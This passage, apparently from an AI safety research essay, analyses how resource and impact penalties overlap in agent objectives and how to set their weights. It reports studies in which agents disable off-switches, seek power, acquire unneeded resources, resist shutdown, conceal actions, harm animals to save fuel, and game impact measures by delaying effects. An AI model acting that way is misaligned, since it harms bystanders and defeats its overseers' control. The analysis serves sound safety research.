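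This swap can happen only if the careful plan uses more of the resource than the careless one. That is the case in the crate level from the experiments of Turner and colleagues, where the shortest path to the goal shoves the crate into a corner permanently and the careful route is slightly longer. Suppose the careful route takes two more steps, and cornering the crate adds 0.1 to D. With λ at 0.67, the careful route reduces the impact penalty by 0.067, so a resource penalty of more than about 0.034 per step would make the agent choose the shorter path again.

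In larger environments, avoiding side effects sometimes takes longer and sometimes doesn't. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of game levels built on the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for making or removing certain patterns of cells, and can wreck fragile green patterns that its reward leaves out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that on levels crowded with green patterns, agents trained with AUP caused 63% of the side effects of an ordinary agent but took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472. A charge per step would penalize the AUP agents much more there. On levels where new cells appear at random, AUP agents caused 39% of the ordinary agent's side effects and finished in 67% of its time, so the same charge would have favored them.

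When resources run short, language-model agents behave somewhat like the agent choosing between A and B. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that give up safety rules to finish a harmless request when the budget is insufficient or the deadline is urgent. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models an aligned tool and a misaligned one, then increases the pressure with messages from simulated managers and other authorities, in some cases by restricting resources. As the pressure rose, models made fewer attempts with the aligned tool before turning to the misaligned one.

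*Instrumental Choices* (2026), by contrast, found that agents rarely broke a rule to get a job done in realistic tasks with little prompting toward misconduct. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful raised the rate of violations more than raising the stakes did, which fits an agent that compares the downsides of two plans. But none of these three studies penalized agents for each unit of resource they used or used a formula to penalize their impact, so they make substitution plausible but don't measure it.

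### When the agent stops altogether

A high enough total penalty leaves the agent with no plan worth carrying out. The clearest published threshold comes from the AUP gridworlds, where Turner and colleagues gave an agent up to 20 steps on a small grid. In four of the five levels, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ended the episode. Each level tested for one kind of bad behavior, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The experimenters subtracted 2 from the agent's performance score for this behavior, but the agent never observed that penalty. For each trial, they drew new auxiliary goals at random, 30 by default, and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes, with random moves in the first 4,000. They varied λ, the discount factor and the number of auxiliary goals.

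When λ was small, the agent in the crate level began to cause the side effect again. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished an episode by reaching the goal, in any level and with any set of random goals. The scaling explains why this limit was the same in every case. Ending the episode leaves the agent unable to achieve any auxiliary goal, so D is exactly 1 and the last step earns 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

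If reaching the goal uses C units of resources, finishing is worth 1 − μC − λ. The resource penalty therefore lowers the value of λ above which the agent stops trying, from 1 to 1 − μC. At the default λ of 0.67, a total resource penalty above 0.33 makes the agent stop. In practice a smaller penalty would be enough, because the agent also incurs impact penalties for moving around on the way, and discounting shrinks the reward, which comes after the penalties.

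So far the two penalties only add up. The D of 1 at the goal comes from the end of the episode and has nothing to do with resources. If using the resources on the way also adds kC to the impact penalty, the plan is worth 1 − μC − λ(1 + kC), and the limit falls to

λ = (1 − μC) / (1 + kC)

D is still 1 at the last step because the scale shrinks with the agent's remaining prospects. Suppose μC and kC are both 0.2. The resource charge alone sets the limit at 0.8, which leaves some room for an agent at the default setting. The overlap lowers the limit to 0.667, so the agent stops.

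These limits apply when success ends the episode. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) used a later version of the crate and pedestrian levels, which gave the agent a reward of 1 for every step it was on the goal square. An agent that stays there for five steps collects up to 5, so a single resource penalty of 0.4 matters much less. The original limits are a better guide for an agent that does one job and then shuts down.

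In SafeLife, Turner gradually raised the penalty weight λ during training to a maximum of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. With a maximum of 0.1, the agent earned 98% of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. The impact formula in these experiments has no scaling step, so the λ values are not comparable with those from the gridworlds, and 1 − λ does not predict where the agent stops.

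An agent that learns by trial and error may also stop before the calculated limit. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested a method that maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost of failures under a cap. With lower caps, the agent failed less often but became more timid. At a cap of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and stood still. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training, which left the agent stuck in a poor solution. *RLVP* (2026) found an extreme version, which it calls the inaction trap, in agents trained on a penalty without any reward for the outcome. Every training run ended with zero success. The limit of 1 − μC therefore marks where a perfect optimizer would stop, and a learning agent may need a wider margin.

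An agent that stops too early can also lead a designer to weaken the wrong penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent is effective, which is safer than starting low. In the gridworlds, the agent can finish its task once λ is just below 1 if there is no resource charge, but with a charge of 0.4, λ must fall below 0.6. A designer who has forgotten the resource charge will blame the impact penalty for the agent's idleness and keep cutting λ, which brings the agent closer to the range where it corners the crate.

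### Missing experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies both a resource weight and an impact weight in the same objective. The two-weight figures for the refused plan, plans A and B, and the lowered limits come from the formula and have not been confirmed in experiments with a trained agent.

The closest experiments vary or fit several penalties on resource use, but don't include an impact penalty. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a benchmark for simulated doctors, scored recorded episodes from four models under five sets of weights on outcome quality, the number of conversational turns and medical tests, and the rate of invalid tests. GLM-5 ranked first under all five, but another model, labeled Q3, ranked last when turns were penalized heavily and second when tests were. Because the episodes were already recorded, the models could not adapt to the different weights. *RideWay*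 (2026) uses people's preferences between pairs of successful runs to fit two penalties together, one for excess tool calls and one for excess conversational turns. Both penalties measure effort, so they can't show how an agent would trade effort against side effects.

### Over-conservatism and intended caution

An idle agent may be well designed. In the off-switch level of the AUP experiments, the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best result is to leave the task unfinished. The version of AUP that learns without a model of its environment compares actions only one step ahead. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, a setting that made it useless in the crate level. A large resource penalty would probably have the same two effects, since an agent that gains nothing from reaching the goal has no reason to disable the switch.

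Some loss of usefulness also comes from a deliberate design choice. An absolute penalty protects the off-switch where a decrease-only penalty fails to, but the forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* warns that it can also impede desirable changes more. A designer who chooses the absolute penalty to protect the off-switch has accepted this drawback, so the plans it rules out are not evidence of double counting.

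An agent is over-conservative when it refuses or distorts plans that its designer would have accepted at the penalty rates she intended. To detect this, she has to score the plans again at those rates. The refused plan would have earned 6 from 4 units, or 1.5 per unit. The agent should therefore have carried it out if she intended a total penalty of 1 per unit, but was right to refuse if she intended 2. In the other pair of plans, it should have chosen A at an intended penalty of 1 per unit and B at 2, even though B damages records. If she finds that last result unacceptable, her λ is too low for the residual impact, whatever she decides about the resources.

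## When the second term is redundant and when it adds something

A designer can decide how heavily to penalize the use of a resource only if she knows what the penalty is for. Officials who compare roads or hospitals have a similar problem when two criteria on a scoresheet rise and fall together and they have to decide whether to drop one. In decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options, two criteria can correlate strongly and still both matter, but it is a mistake to count the same value twice.

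### Telling one value from two

The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) is a British manual for officials who score options against several criteria. It tells them to remove double counting before they choose, because an effect that appears twice will probably get more weight than it deserves. A transport appraisal, for example, may list both the number of accidents a road scheme would prevent and the money saved by preventing them. Both figures help people understand the scheme, but adding both to its score counts the same accidents twice.

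Other pairs only look like double counting. A drug company might score new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need. These usually go together, since a widespread and serious disease means many customers. The Department for Communities and Local Government suggests a question for such cases. If two compounds cost the same to develop, promise the same financial return and match on everything else except medical need, would the company prefer the one that meets the greater need? If so, medical need matters to it for some reason besides money. Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose mission includes extending human life, might well prefer that compound. A company that makes only generic drugs might be indifferent, in which case scoring both would count one value twice. Whether the two scores double count therefore depends on what the company values, which can't be determined from the scores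 alone.

The manual also recommends checking whether preferences are independent, meaning that an official can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. Preferences about trifle ingredients fail this check, because how much someone enjoys more custard depends on how much jelly and sponge there is. According to the manual, the check will reveal double counting, since anyone scoring a duplicate criterion will want to look at the scores for the original. That seems too optimistic, because an official can fill in the number of accidents and the money saved without comparing them, and an engineer can do the same with server costs and attainable utilities, so the question about the two compounds is the better test.

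Correlations can at least show a designer which pairs of objectives to ask about. In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues reanalyzed a completed study of 13 plans for a wastewater system near Zürich. They put each plan's performance on each objective on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between every pair of objectives. Of the 153 pairs, 15 had a correlation above 0.8.

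Two objectives can be highly correlated for several reasons. They may overlap in meaning, like the ecological quality of a lake and its water quality. A resource penalty on computing capacity and an impact penalty on gains in computing capacity would overlap in this way. One objective may be a means to the other, as keeping phosphorus out of a lake is a means of preventing too much algae. Resources are similarly a means to power. Or the two may share a cause. Neglecting sewer pipes leads to both broken pipes and contaminated groundwater, which are separate problems. A big job may likewise need many servers and disturb many records, and a designer can reasonably penalize both.

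Correlations also depend on which options someone has thought of. The Swiss plans came from a table of strategies, which produced clusters of plans that did well or badly on several objectives at once. An agent's test plans could mislead its designer in the same way. If she tests only big, messy plans and small, tidy ones, C and D will correlate almost perfectly. The correlation will drop once the agent finds a small, messy plan.

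Marttunen and colleagues also tried removing six objectives that seemed to matter little. The top-ranked plan changed for only one of the ten stakeholders whose priorities the original study had recorded. This supports dropping such objectives when the list of options is fixed, as it was there. But an agent searches for new plans, and it might find one that does badly only on an objective its designer has dropped.

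Keeping both criteria has its own risk. Marttunen and colleagues cite earlier studies of "splitting bias", in which dividing an objective into two could raise its total weight without adding information. A designer who sets separate weights for resources and impact may therefore penalize them more in total than if she had set one weight for both.

### What the resource charge is for

A designer might penalize an agent's resource use because the owner has to pay for the resources. She might also use it as a proxy for impact, assuming an agent with a small budget can't disturb much. Or she might want to keep the agent from gaining power.

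We can use the drug company's question to separate these reasons. Suppose two plans finish a job equally well and have the same true impact, including on what the agent can do afterward, but one uses five servers and the other uses one.

If the owner pays for the servers, the designer prefers the plan that uses only one. The operator of the DN42 agent would have minded the bill even if the servers had sat idle. Money matters in its own right, so an impact penalty doesn't replace a penalty for spending it.

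If the designer penalized server use only as a proxy for impact, she has no reason to prefer either plan, because both have the same impact. The same is true if she wanted to limit the agent's power, because both plans leave it equally powerful. In either case, D already measures what she cares about, so C can help only where D measures it badly.

The check for independent preferences helps somewhat here. A designer who worries about the rent can put a price on two more servers without knowing the rest of the plan, but one who worries about power will first want to know whether the servers can run anything or only the approved job.

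Even a charge for spending the owner's money can overlap with an impact penalty that counts losses, if the agent can keep drawing on the account. Spending $10 then leaves the agent less for every auxiliary goal that costs money. The owner loses only what the $10 could have bought, so the two terms mostly count the same loss. If the agent can't use the account for anything else, only the resource charge counts the spending, because AUP measures the agent's options, which may be quite different from the owner's.

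Designers often have more than one reason to penalize resource use. Suppose a penalty of 0.15 per server includes 0.10 for the rent and 0.05 because the designer distrusts an agent with spare machines. Adding a good impact penalty makes only the 0.05 redundant. If the designer removed the whole resource penalty, the agent could waste the owner's money on anything with a low impact.

### Two measures of the same harm

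When the resource charge stands in for impact or guards against power, C and D are two imperfect measures of one thing. Elementary statistics then gives the best way to combine them. Suppose that H is the true harm of a plan, and that the designer has rescaled both measures to the same units, so that

C = H + e₁ and D = H + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ average zero. The designer wants to penalize the agent by 1 for each unit of harm, so the total penalty should be as close to H as possible. A penalty of μC + λD equals (μ + λ)H plus some error, so the weights must sum to one for the penalty to be right on average at every level of harm. If she gives each measure a weight of 1, the weights sum to two and the penalty is about 2H, which is what double counting means in this setting.

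A second measure can still improve the penalty, because averaging the two measures partly cancels their errors. If both errors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the average's error is (1 + ρ)/2. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is 0.5, half the error variance of one measure alone. If ρ is 0.9, it is 0.95, so the second measure adds almost nothing.

ρ is the correlation between the errors in C and D, not between C and D themselves. Suppose the true harm varies across plans with a variance of 9, and the two errors are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. C and D then have a correlation of 0.9 because both track the harm, but averaging them still halves the error variance. A high correlation between C and D therefore doesn't prove that one of them is redundant. To find ρ, a designer needs an independent check on the true harm, such as people reviewing what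 the agent did.

The best weights are unequal if one measure is more accurate. Suppose D has an error variance of 1 and C, as a cruder measure of harm, has an error variance of 4. The weight on D that minimizes the error is

λ = (4 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ), with μ = 1 − λ

| Correlation between the errors | Weight on D | Weight on C | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
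| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

When the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the best weight on C is zero, although C still carries information about the harm. In general, the cruder measure becomes redundant when this correlation equals the ratio of the errors' standard deviations, which is 1/2 here.

Above that point, the formula gives C a negative weight, because subtracting some of C removes part of the error that the two measures share. This makes sense for an outside observer estimating harm, but in an agent's objective it would reward the agent for using more resources, so a designer should set the weight to zero instead.

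None of this applies to the part of C that covers the owner's money. That part measures a different loss, so the designer gives it a separate penalty and adds that to the penalty for harm.

### Plans that fool one of the measures

The calculation treats the errors as random, but an agent that searches for high scores will favor plans whose harm the measures miss, so the errors in its chosen plans will be worse than average. This is the best argument for keeping both terms, because C and D miss different harms.

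Suppose D tracks a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. The agent could build a device that monitors its behavior and intervenes whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake, holding it to the survival prospects it had at the start. The attainable utility of the auxiliary goal would never change, so D would be zero even as the agent became far more able to achieve its actual task. But building the device and gaining that power would probably take material and computing time, so a penalty on resource use would still discourage the plan.

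An energy penalty fails to deter some harmful plans. Deleting a hospital's patient records takes almost no electricity. If the meter covers a whole building, the agent can also offset its own consumption by switching off other people's equipment. An impact penalty would count the lost records and the switched-off equipment if its auxiliary goals depended on them.

These cases justify having a second term, but they may not justify giving both terms full weight. In the following invented example, the designer again wants a penalty of 1 per unit of true harm. An ordinary plan does 1 unit of harm, and both measures register it correctly. Two harmful plans each do 10 units, and each registers as zero on one of the measures.

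| Plan | Reward | True harm | C | D | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Harmful, missed by D | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Harmful, missed by C | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The agent should carry out the ordinary plan and refuse the others. With weights that sum to one, it chooses a harmful plan, because a plan that escapes one measure receives only half the penalty it should. With full weight on both, it refuses everything, including the ordinary plan, which is penalized twice. Weights of 0.7 give the right choice in all three cases, but they penalize ordinary plans 40% too much in order to guard against plans that escape one measure.

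If the harmful plans earned 8 instead of 6, each weight would have to be above 0.8 to stop them. The two weights would then sum to more than 1.6, but the agent accepts the ordinary plan only if they sum to less than 1.5. No pair of weights would work, so the designer would have to choose between blocking the ordinary plan and allowing at least one harmful plan.

If she thought this through and chose full weight on both measures, it wouldn't be double counting. If she wants a total weight of 1.4 or 2, dividing it between the measures is also safer than putting it all on one, because even a weight of 2 on D alone does not penalize the plan that D misses.

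The second term provides no insurance against a harmful plan that both measures miss. An agent that emails a confidential customer list to a competitor uses hardly any resources, and the email may not affect any of the agent's auxiliary goals. In that case C and D are both close to zero, and doubling the weights leaves the penalty close to zero. The second term adds more when its blind spots overlap less with those of the first, and the designer can learn how much they overlap only by looking for plans that both measures miss.

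### Careful plans that use more resources

The resource penalty and the impact penalty favor different actions when avoiding harm takes extra time or material. A small example is the Box level, a version of the crate level in which the safe path is again longer. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for every step.

The deduction of 1 per step penalizes the use of time, which is a resource, so this objective already combined both penalties. Without an impact penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner. With a relative reachability or attainable-utility penalty, it took the safe path almost every time, whichever baseline the experimenters used. The reward of 50 was large enough that neither penalty made the agent give up.

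The simpler penalty, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed. Moving the box in either direction is irreversible, so both paths incurred the maximum impact penalty and the per-step penalty favored the one into the corner. Adding an impact term helps only if it penalizes the careless plan more than the careful one.

The experimenters tried eight impact weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score, which included whether the agent behaved safely. They never varied the penalty per step. Their result shows that some impact weight can overcome a modest time penalty, but a designer who doesn't know the hidden score would have trouble finding that weight.

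Krakovna and colleagues also suggest that a future version of their measure could account for the reward an agent loses on the way to a state. In the Box level, this would create some overlap, because the agent would be penalized for each step it took and could be penalized again, through the impact penalty, for the steps it would need to get back.

*HarvestBench* sets up the same conflict for language models. Nine models drove tractors through a pasture to collect corn, making 7,201 decisions. When an animal blocked the way, the model could swerve or drive over it, which used no extra fuel. Swerving used 2 extra units of fuel in 73% of cases, 4 or more in 5%, and none in 22%. A tractor lost 10 units when it hit a rock, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models were able to take fuel losses into account. Each tractor had more than enough fuel to collect the corn without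 hitting anything.

Models drove over the animal in between 0.4% of encounters (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8% (OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini). In these runs, the instructions listed morality as one of three things that counted toward the score, without defining it. When the experimenters left morality out, all six reasoning models they could compare drove over at least 84% of the animals.

Higher fuel prices made some models drive over more animals. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, drove over about 17% of the animals when swerving cost 1 unit and 38.7% when it cost 8. A 1% increase in the price raised the share of animals it drove over by about half a percent. Four of the six models tested this way showed a statistically clear increase, although the rise for Terra was only about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini barely reacted. This tests the trade-off between resources and side effects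 more directly than the studies of agents under pressure do, because the experimenters changed the price itself.

Reducing the fuel needed to swerve would not have solved the problem, since some models drove over animals even when swerving used no fuel. Telling the models that the treatment of animals counted toward their score worked much better. The rate at which Sonnet 5 drove over animals fell from 19.0% to 0.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 7.5% to 0.4%. In this game, an explicit term for the side effect therefore achieved what no penalty on fuel use could have. But the experimenters scored the treatment of animals only when swerving used the standard 2 units of fuel, so nobody knows whether the effect would hold at 8 units.

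The models could also steal corn from a neighbor. After the first trip, stealing corn took 12 units of fuel, while getting the crew's own corn took 40, and there were fewer animals on the route. A stricter fuel penalty would therefore encourage theft while sparing some animals. Because fuel use correlated positively with harm to animals but negatively with theft, a designer has to check separately whether a resource penalty covers each kind of harm.

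*HarvestBench* shows how models behave when care uses more fuel. However, the game's designers chose these prices and routes, so it doesn't show how often care uses more fuel in real jobs.

### Resource use and power-seeking

Other studies come closer to measuring how resources and harm are related in an agent's work. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven language models maintain a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment. The models completed 2,800 tasks under four versions of the instructions. Some versions included a threat to terminate a model that failed too many tests, and some included a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Another language model judged whether each agent had done anything beyond what its task required.

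The judge flagged 1.82% of tasks for power-seeking. Unauthorized changes to the environment, the category closest to impact, averaged 2.38% across models. Acquiring unnecessary resources averaged 0.87%, and resisting shutdown, expanding autonomy and concealing actions were each below 0.4%. People reviewed the 51 flagged tasks and rejected 11 of the judge's verdicts.

It is unclear from these results whether models that acquire resources more often also change the environment more often. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of resource acquisition, at 3.7%, and a 2.6% rate of environment changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 0.3% and 7.5%, though Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its behavior to hallucination. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between the two rates across the seven models is about 0.07, and the rank correlation is about 0.5. Seven models are too few to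 choose between these figures.

Azarm and colleagues scored behavior with a combined judge so that a single act, such as installing a backdoor, would not count as both concealment and self-preservation. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting in a total, but it may also hide some of the overlap between the categories.

The study's figures on time, measured in turns, are more informative. A turn is one command and its result, so the number of turns is a measure of resource use. Agents that took 16 to 20 turns on a task sought power in 8.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% for those that finished in five or fewer. The correlation between turns and power-seeking was only 0.098, but this understates the relationship. Power-seeking was so rare that the correlation would have been only about 0.23 even if every flagged task had been among the longest.

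Power-seeking was therefore more common in long tasks, but a penalty on each turn would still be a poor substitute for a penalty on power-seeking, because more than 90% of tasks in the 16-to-20-turn group involved none. Azarm and colleagues treat turns as a sign of difficulty. Difficult tasks may cause both long runs and misbehavior, in which case penalizing turns wouldn't necessarily make the agent behave better. xAI's Grok 4 Fast had almost no flagged behavior, but it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. A penalty on each turn might produce agents like Grok 4 Fast, which misbehave less partly because they do less.

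The resource category in *SysAdmin* also differs from C. The judge counted only resources beyond what the task required, while C includes all resources used. An agent that needed a lot of computing power for its task would have a high C even though the judge counted nothing against it.

In text adventure games, power and harm often rise together. MACHIAVELLI is a set of 134 such games with labels for ethical violations and for several kinds of power, including money and physical energy. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to earn points in ten of the games. They then steered the agents without retraining them, by combining each agent's own preferences with predictions from separate programs about which choices involved things like killing or gaining money.

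On a scale where random choice scores 100, the unsteered agents scored 164 for power and 162 for ethical violations. When the predictions had complete control and targeted one kind of behavior at a time, the averages fell to 88 and 95. The agents' share of the available points also fell, from 29.7% to 11.9%, no better than choosing at random. With equal control, the scores were 96 and 100, and the agents earned 15.6% of the points.

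The study also included an agent trained with penalties for immoral acts, harm to other characters and power-seeking. It scored about 106 for both power and violations and still earned 27.7% of the points, so overlapping penalties don't always make an agent useless. But the study didn't include an agent with only one of these penalties, so the comparison can't show whether any of them was redundant.

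Mujtaba and colleagues then calculated how the behaviors correlated as they steered the agents. Power-seeking had a strong positive correlation with killing, physical harm and stealing, so an agent steered away from one of these would often do less of the others. Deception and spying became more common as killing and power-seeking became less common, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games.

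The power score combines money and energy with social influence and effects on well-being, so its correlations may not hold for money or energy alone. If they do, a penalty on those resources in these games would also partly discourage killing, and a designer who combined it with a penalty on killing, both at full weight, would risk penalizing the same behavior twice. The resource penalty could also make deception more common, so she would need a separate term to discourage it.

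## Setting the two weights together

A designer who keeps both terms has to choose μ and λ together, because λ already sets part of the penalty on resource use. Suppose she wants the agent to lose 1.5 for each unit of resource it uses, and k is 1. She switches off the impact penalty, tunes μ, and finds that 1.5 gives the behavior she wants. A colleague switches off the resource penalty and tunes λ instead. He also arrives at 1.5, since each unit of resource adds 1 to D. Each weight is right when used alone, but with both terms in the objective, the agent loses 1.5 + 1.5 × 1 = 3 per unit, twice the intended penalty.

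### Solving for both weights

To avoid this, the designer needs two prices. Let p be the total she wants the agent to lose per unit of resource, and q the amount she wants it to lose per unit of residual impact. The objective actually subtracts μ + λk for the first and λ for the second, so the weights that match her prices are

λ = q and μ = p − kq

She sets λ first, because no other term in the objective penalizes residual impact. She then sets μ to the part of the resource price that the impact penalty doesn't already cover. With p at 1.5 and both q and k at 1, μ is 0.5.

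Under these weights, plan A, which rents four machines, scores 10 − 2 − 4 = 4. Plan B, which rents one machine and damages other people's records, scores 10 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the agent chooses B. This choice matches the penalties the designer intended, because renting three fewer machines reduces the total penalty by 4.5 and the damage adds only 3.5. If she had wanted a total penalty of 1 per machine, μ would be zero and A would win by 6 to 5.5.

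If she wants a total penalty of only 0.5 per unit of resources, the formula gives μ = −0.5, which rewards resource use. The impact penalty subtracts 1 per unit and the reward adds back 0.5, but the total is correct only where resources raise D at the expected rate. For the agent with prepaid computing credits, k was 0.1 up to the tenth credit and zero after that. If its designer meant the total penalty to be 0.05 per credit, and q is 1, then μ is −0.05. An agent with 10 credits would gain 0.05 for every useless credit it ordered, so it would keep ordering them. A negative μ is a sign that the designer has to change the formula, for instance by penalizing only residual impact.

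Halving both weights doesn't fix the problem. With both at 1, the total penalty per unit of resource in plans A and B is 2. Halving them reduces it to 1, which may be what the designer wanted, but also halves the penalty on residual impact. A now scores 6 and B scores 7.25, so the agent still chooses B. The choice depends on k + μ/λ, the amount of residual impact the agent will accept to save one unit of resource. The agent prefers A only when this figure is below 7/6, but it is 2 whether both weights are 1 or 0.5.

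An agent that uses several kinds of resource needs a separate μ for each, with the same λ throughout. A server that can run anything might have a k of 1, while a translation credit that no auxiliary goal can use has a k of 0. If q is 1 and the designer wants to penalize the use of either by 1.5, then μ is 0.5 for the server and 1.5 for the credit, so a single μ would give the wrong penalty for at least one of them.

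### Estimating the overlap

The formula needs a value for k, the amount that one more unit of resource adds to D when nothing else about the plan changes. An obvious way to find it is to sample some plans, record C and D for each, and fit a straight line. Unfortunately the slope of that line is

k + Cov(C, E) / Var(C)

where Cov(C, E) is the covariance of resource use and residual impact across the sample, and Var(C) is the variance of resource use. The slope equals k only if plans that use more resources do neither more nor less residual damage than the others.

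Plans A and B don't meet this condition. A has C = 4 and D = 4, and B has C = 1 and D = 4.5, so the line through them has a slope of −1/6, although the true k is 1. The slope is negative because the plan with fewer machines does more damage. A designer who relied on this estimate and wanted a total weight of 1 on resource use would set μ to 1.17, and the actual total would be 2.17.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a small, tidy plan has C = 1 and D = 1, while a big, messy plan has C = 5 and D = 9, where 4 of the 9 is residual impact. The slope is now 2. A designer who wanted a total penalty of 1.5 per unit of C would conclude that she needed to add a reward of 0.5 per unit, and the agent's actual penalty would be only 0.5 per unit.

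A controlled comparison is safer. The designer takes one plan, adds a server that the plan doesn't use, and recalculates D. An idle server still raises an attainable-utility penalty, because that penalty depends on what the agent could do with the server. She then repeats the comparison for agents with different stocks of the resource, since k can change with the stock. She also repeats it for plans that do damage, because an extra credit can offset part of the loss and make k negative under an absolute penalty.

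She will probably end up with a range for k, and she can choose whether to err toward too high or too low a penalty on resource use. If k is between 0.5 and 1, p is 1.5 and q is 1, then setting μ to 1 gives a total penalty per unit of resource use between 1.5 and 2, which is never less than she intended. Setting μ to 0.5 gives a total between 1 and 1.5, which is never more than she intended.

Even a careful estimate can fail once an agent optimizes against it. The agent's total penalty per unit of resource is p − q(k − k′), where k is the designer's estimate and k′ is the true figure for the plan at hand. The penalty is therefore lowest in plans where resources raise D the least, and an agent that searches widely will find those plans, whether or not the designer sampled any. *Towards a New Impact Measure* acknowledges that impact measures reward an agent for reducing the measured penalty.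 One tactic it describes is delaying an impact until after the measured period. If an agent arranged for its servers to arrive after that period, k′ would be zero, and with p at 1.5 the penalty would be 0.5 per server.

The post also suggests penalizing, as a defense, any action that fails to improve the agent's prospects for its own goal compared with doing nothing. This might stop some detours, but it would still allow the late delivery if the servers helped with the task. The designer can also re-estimate k from the plans the trained agent chooses, then retrain the agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, recommend testing a penalty in a series of environments increasingly close to real use, with some deliberately extreme inputs, much as a bank stress-tests a trading program. A constant k is most likely to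 fail on extreme inputs.

### Lowering λ until the agent acts

The formula also assumes that the designer knows q, which is how bad she considers each unit of residual impact. Often she doesn't and has to find λ by trial and error. The usual method is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that lowering the weight step by step is safe, because nobody knows how fast to lower it. A designer might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. Lindner and colleagues agree that with any fixed step size, the AI can go straight from inaction to unsafe behavior, and say that other common tuning procedures have the same problem.

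A small calculation shows when this happens. The task reward has a maximum, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, so that an enormous reward cannot outweigh a large impact. Here the maximum is 1, and doing nothing scores 0. A useful plan has a reward of 0.5 and a D of 1, and a harmful plan has a reward of 1 and a D of 10. The useful plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.5. The harmful plan beats the useful one once λ falls below its extra reward divided by its extra impact, which is 0.5/9, or about 0.056.

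The useful range therefore runs from 0.5 down to 0.056, a factor of 9. A designer who halves λ each time will land in it at least three times. If she instead starts at 10 and subtracts 1 each time, she will skip it, going from 1, where the agent does nothing, to 0, where it carries out the harmful plan. Cutting λ by a constant fraction is safer than subtracting a constant amount, but she still needs some idea of how much more impact the harmful plans have than the useful ones. If the harmful plan had a D of only 1.5, it would beat doing nothing at a λ of 0.67, before the useful plan did, and there would be no useful range. Armstrong and Levinstein think this could happen in practice, because the mere news that an AI had done something might influence economic policy or the future of AI, in which case every useful action would have a large impact.

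Penalizing resource use moves both ends of the range. The next table uses the same two plans and values of D, but subtracts μ for each unit of resource used.

| μ | Resources used by the useful plan | Resources used by the harmful plan | Useful range of λ | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 0.056 to 0.5 | factor of 9 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0.078 to 0.2 | factor of 2.6 |
| 0.15 | 3 | 1 | none | – |
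| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.033 to 0.4 | factor of 12 |

If the useful plan needs more resources than the harmful one, the resource penalty narrows the useful range of λ and eventually closes it. At a μ of 0.1, a designer who divides λ by 3 each time could go from 0.21 to 0.07 and miss the range. If the harmful plan needs more resources, the penalty makes tuning safer. A designer who adds a resource penalty after tuning λ can't assume that λ is still in the useful range.

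She can avoid part of this problem by changing μ as she lowers λ, keeping μ = p − kλ. The objective then becomes R − pC − λE, so the total penalty per unit of resource use stays at p, and lowering λ reduces only the penalty for residual impact. This works once λ is below p/k. Above that, the rule would make μ negative, and the μ term would reward resource use. She should therefore hold μ at zero and accept that the agent is penalized more than p per unit of resource use until λ comes down.

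*Towards a New Impact Measure* describes this procedure in terms of an impact budget, which the designer starts very small and raises slowly, stopping as soon as the agent is useful. One reader objected that this invites abuse by greedy people. Turner agreed, but saw no reliable automatic way to find the lowest level that is both workable and safe. A second weight makes this abuse harder to police, because someone who wants more output can also get it by lowering μ, which looks like an accounting decision.

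### Measuring impact against a small action

The value of λ depends on the units of the task reward and the impact penalty because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, λ generally has to convert one into the other. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 for AUP and 0.2 for relative reachability in the gridworld experiments, so a weight that suits one impact measure is a poor guide to the weight for another.

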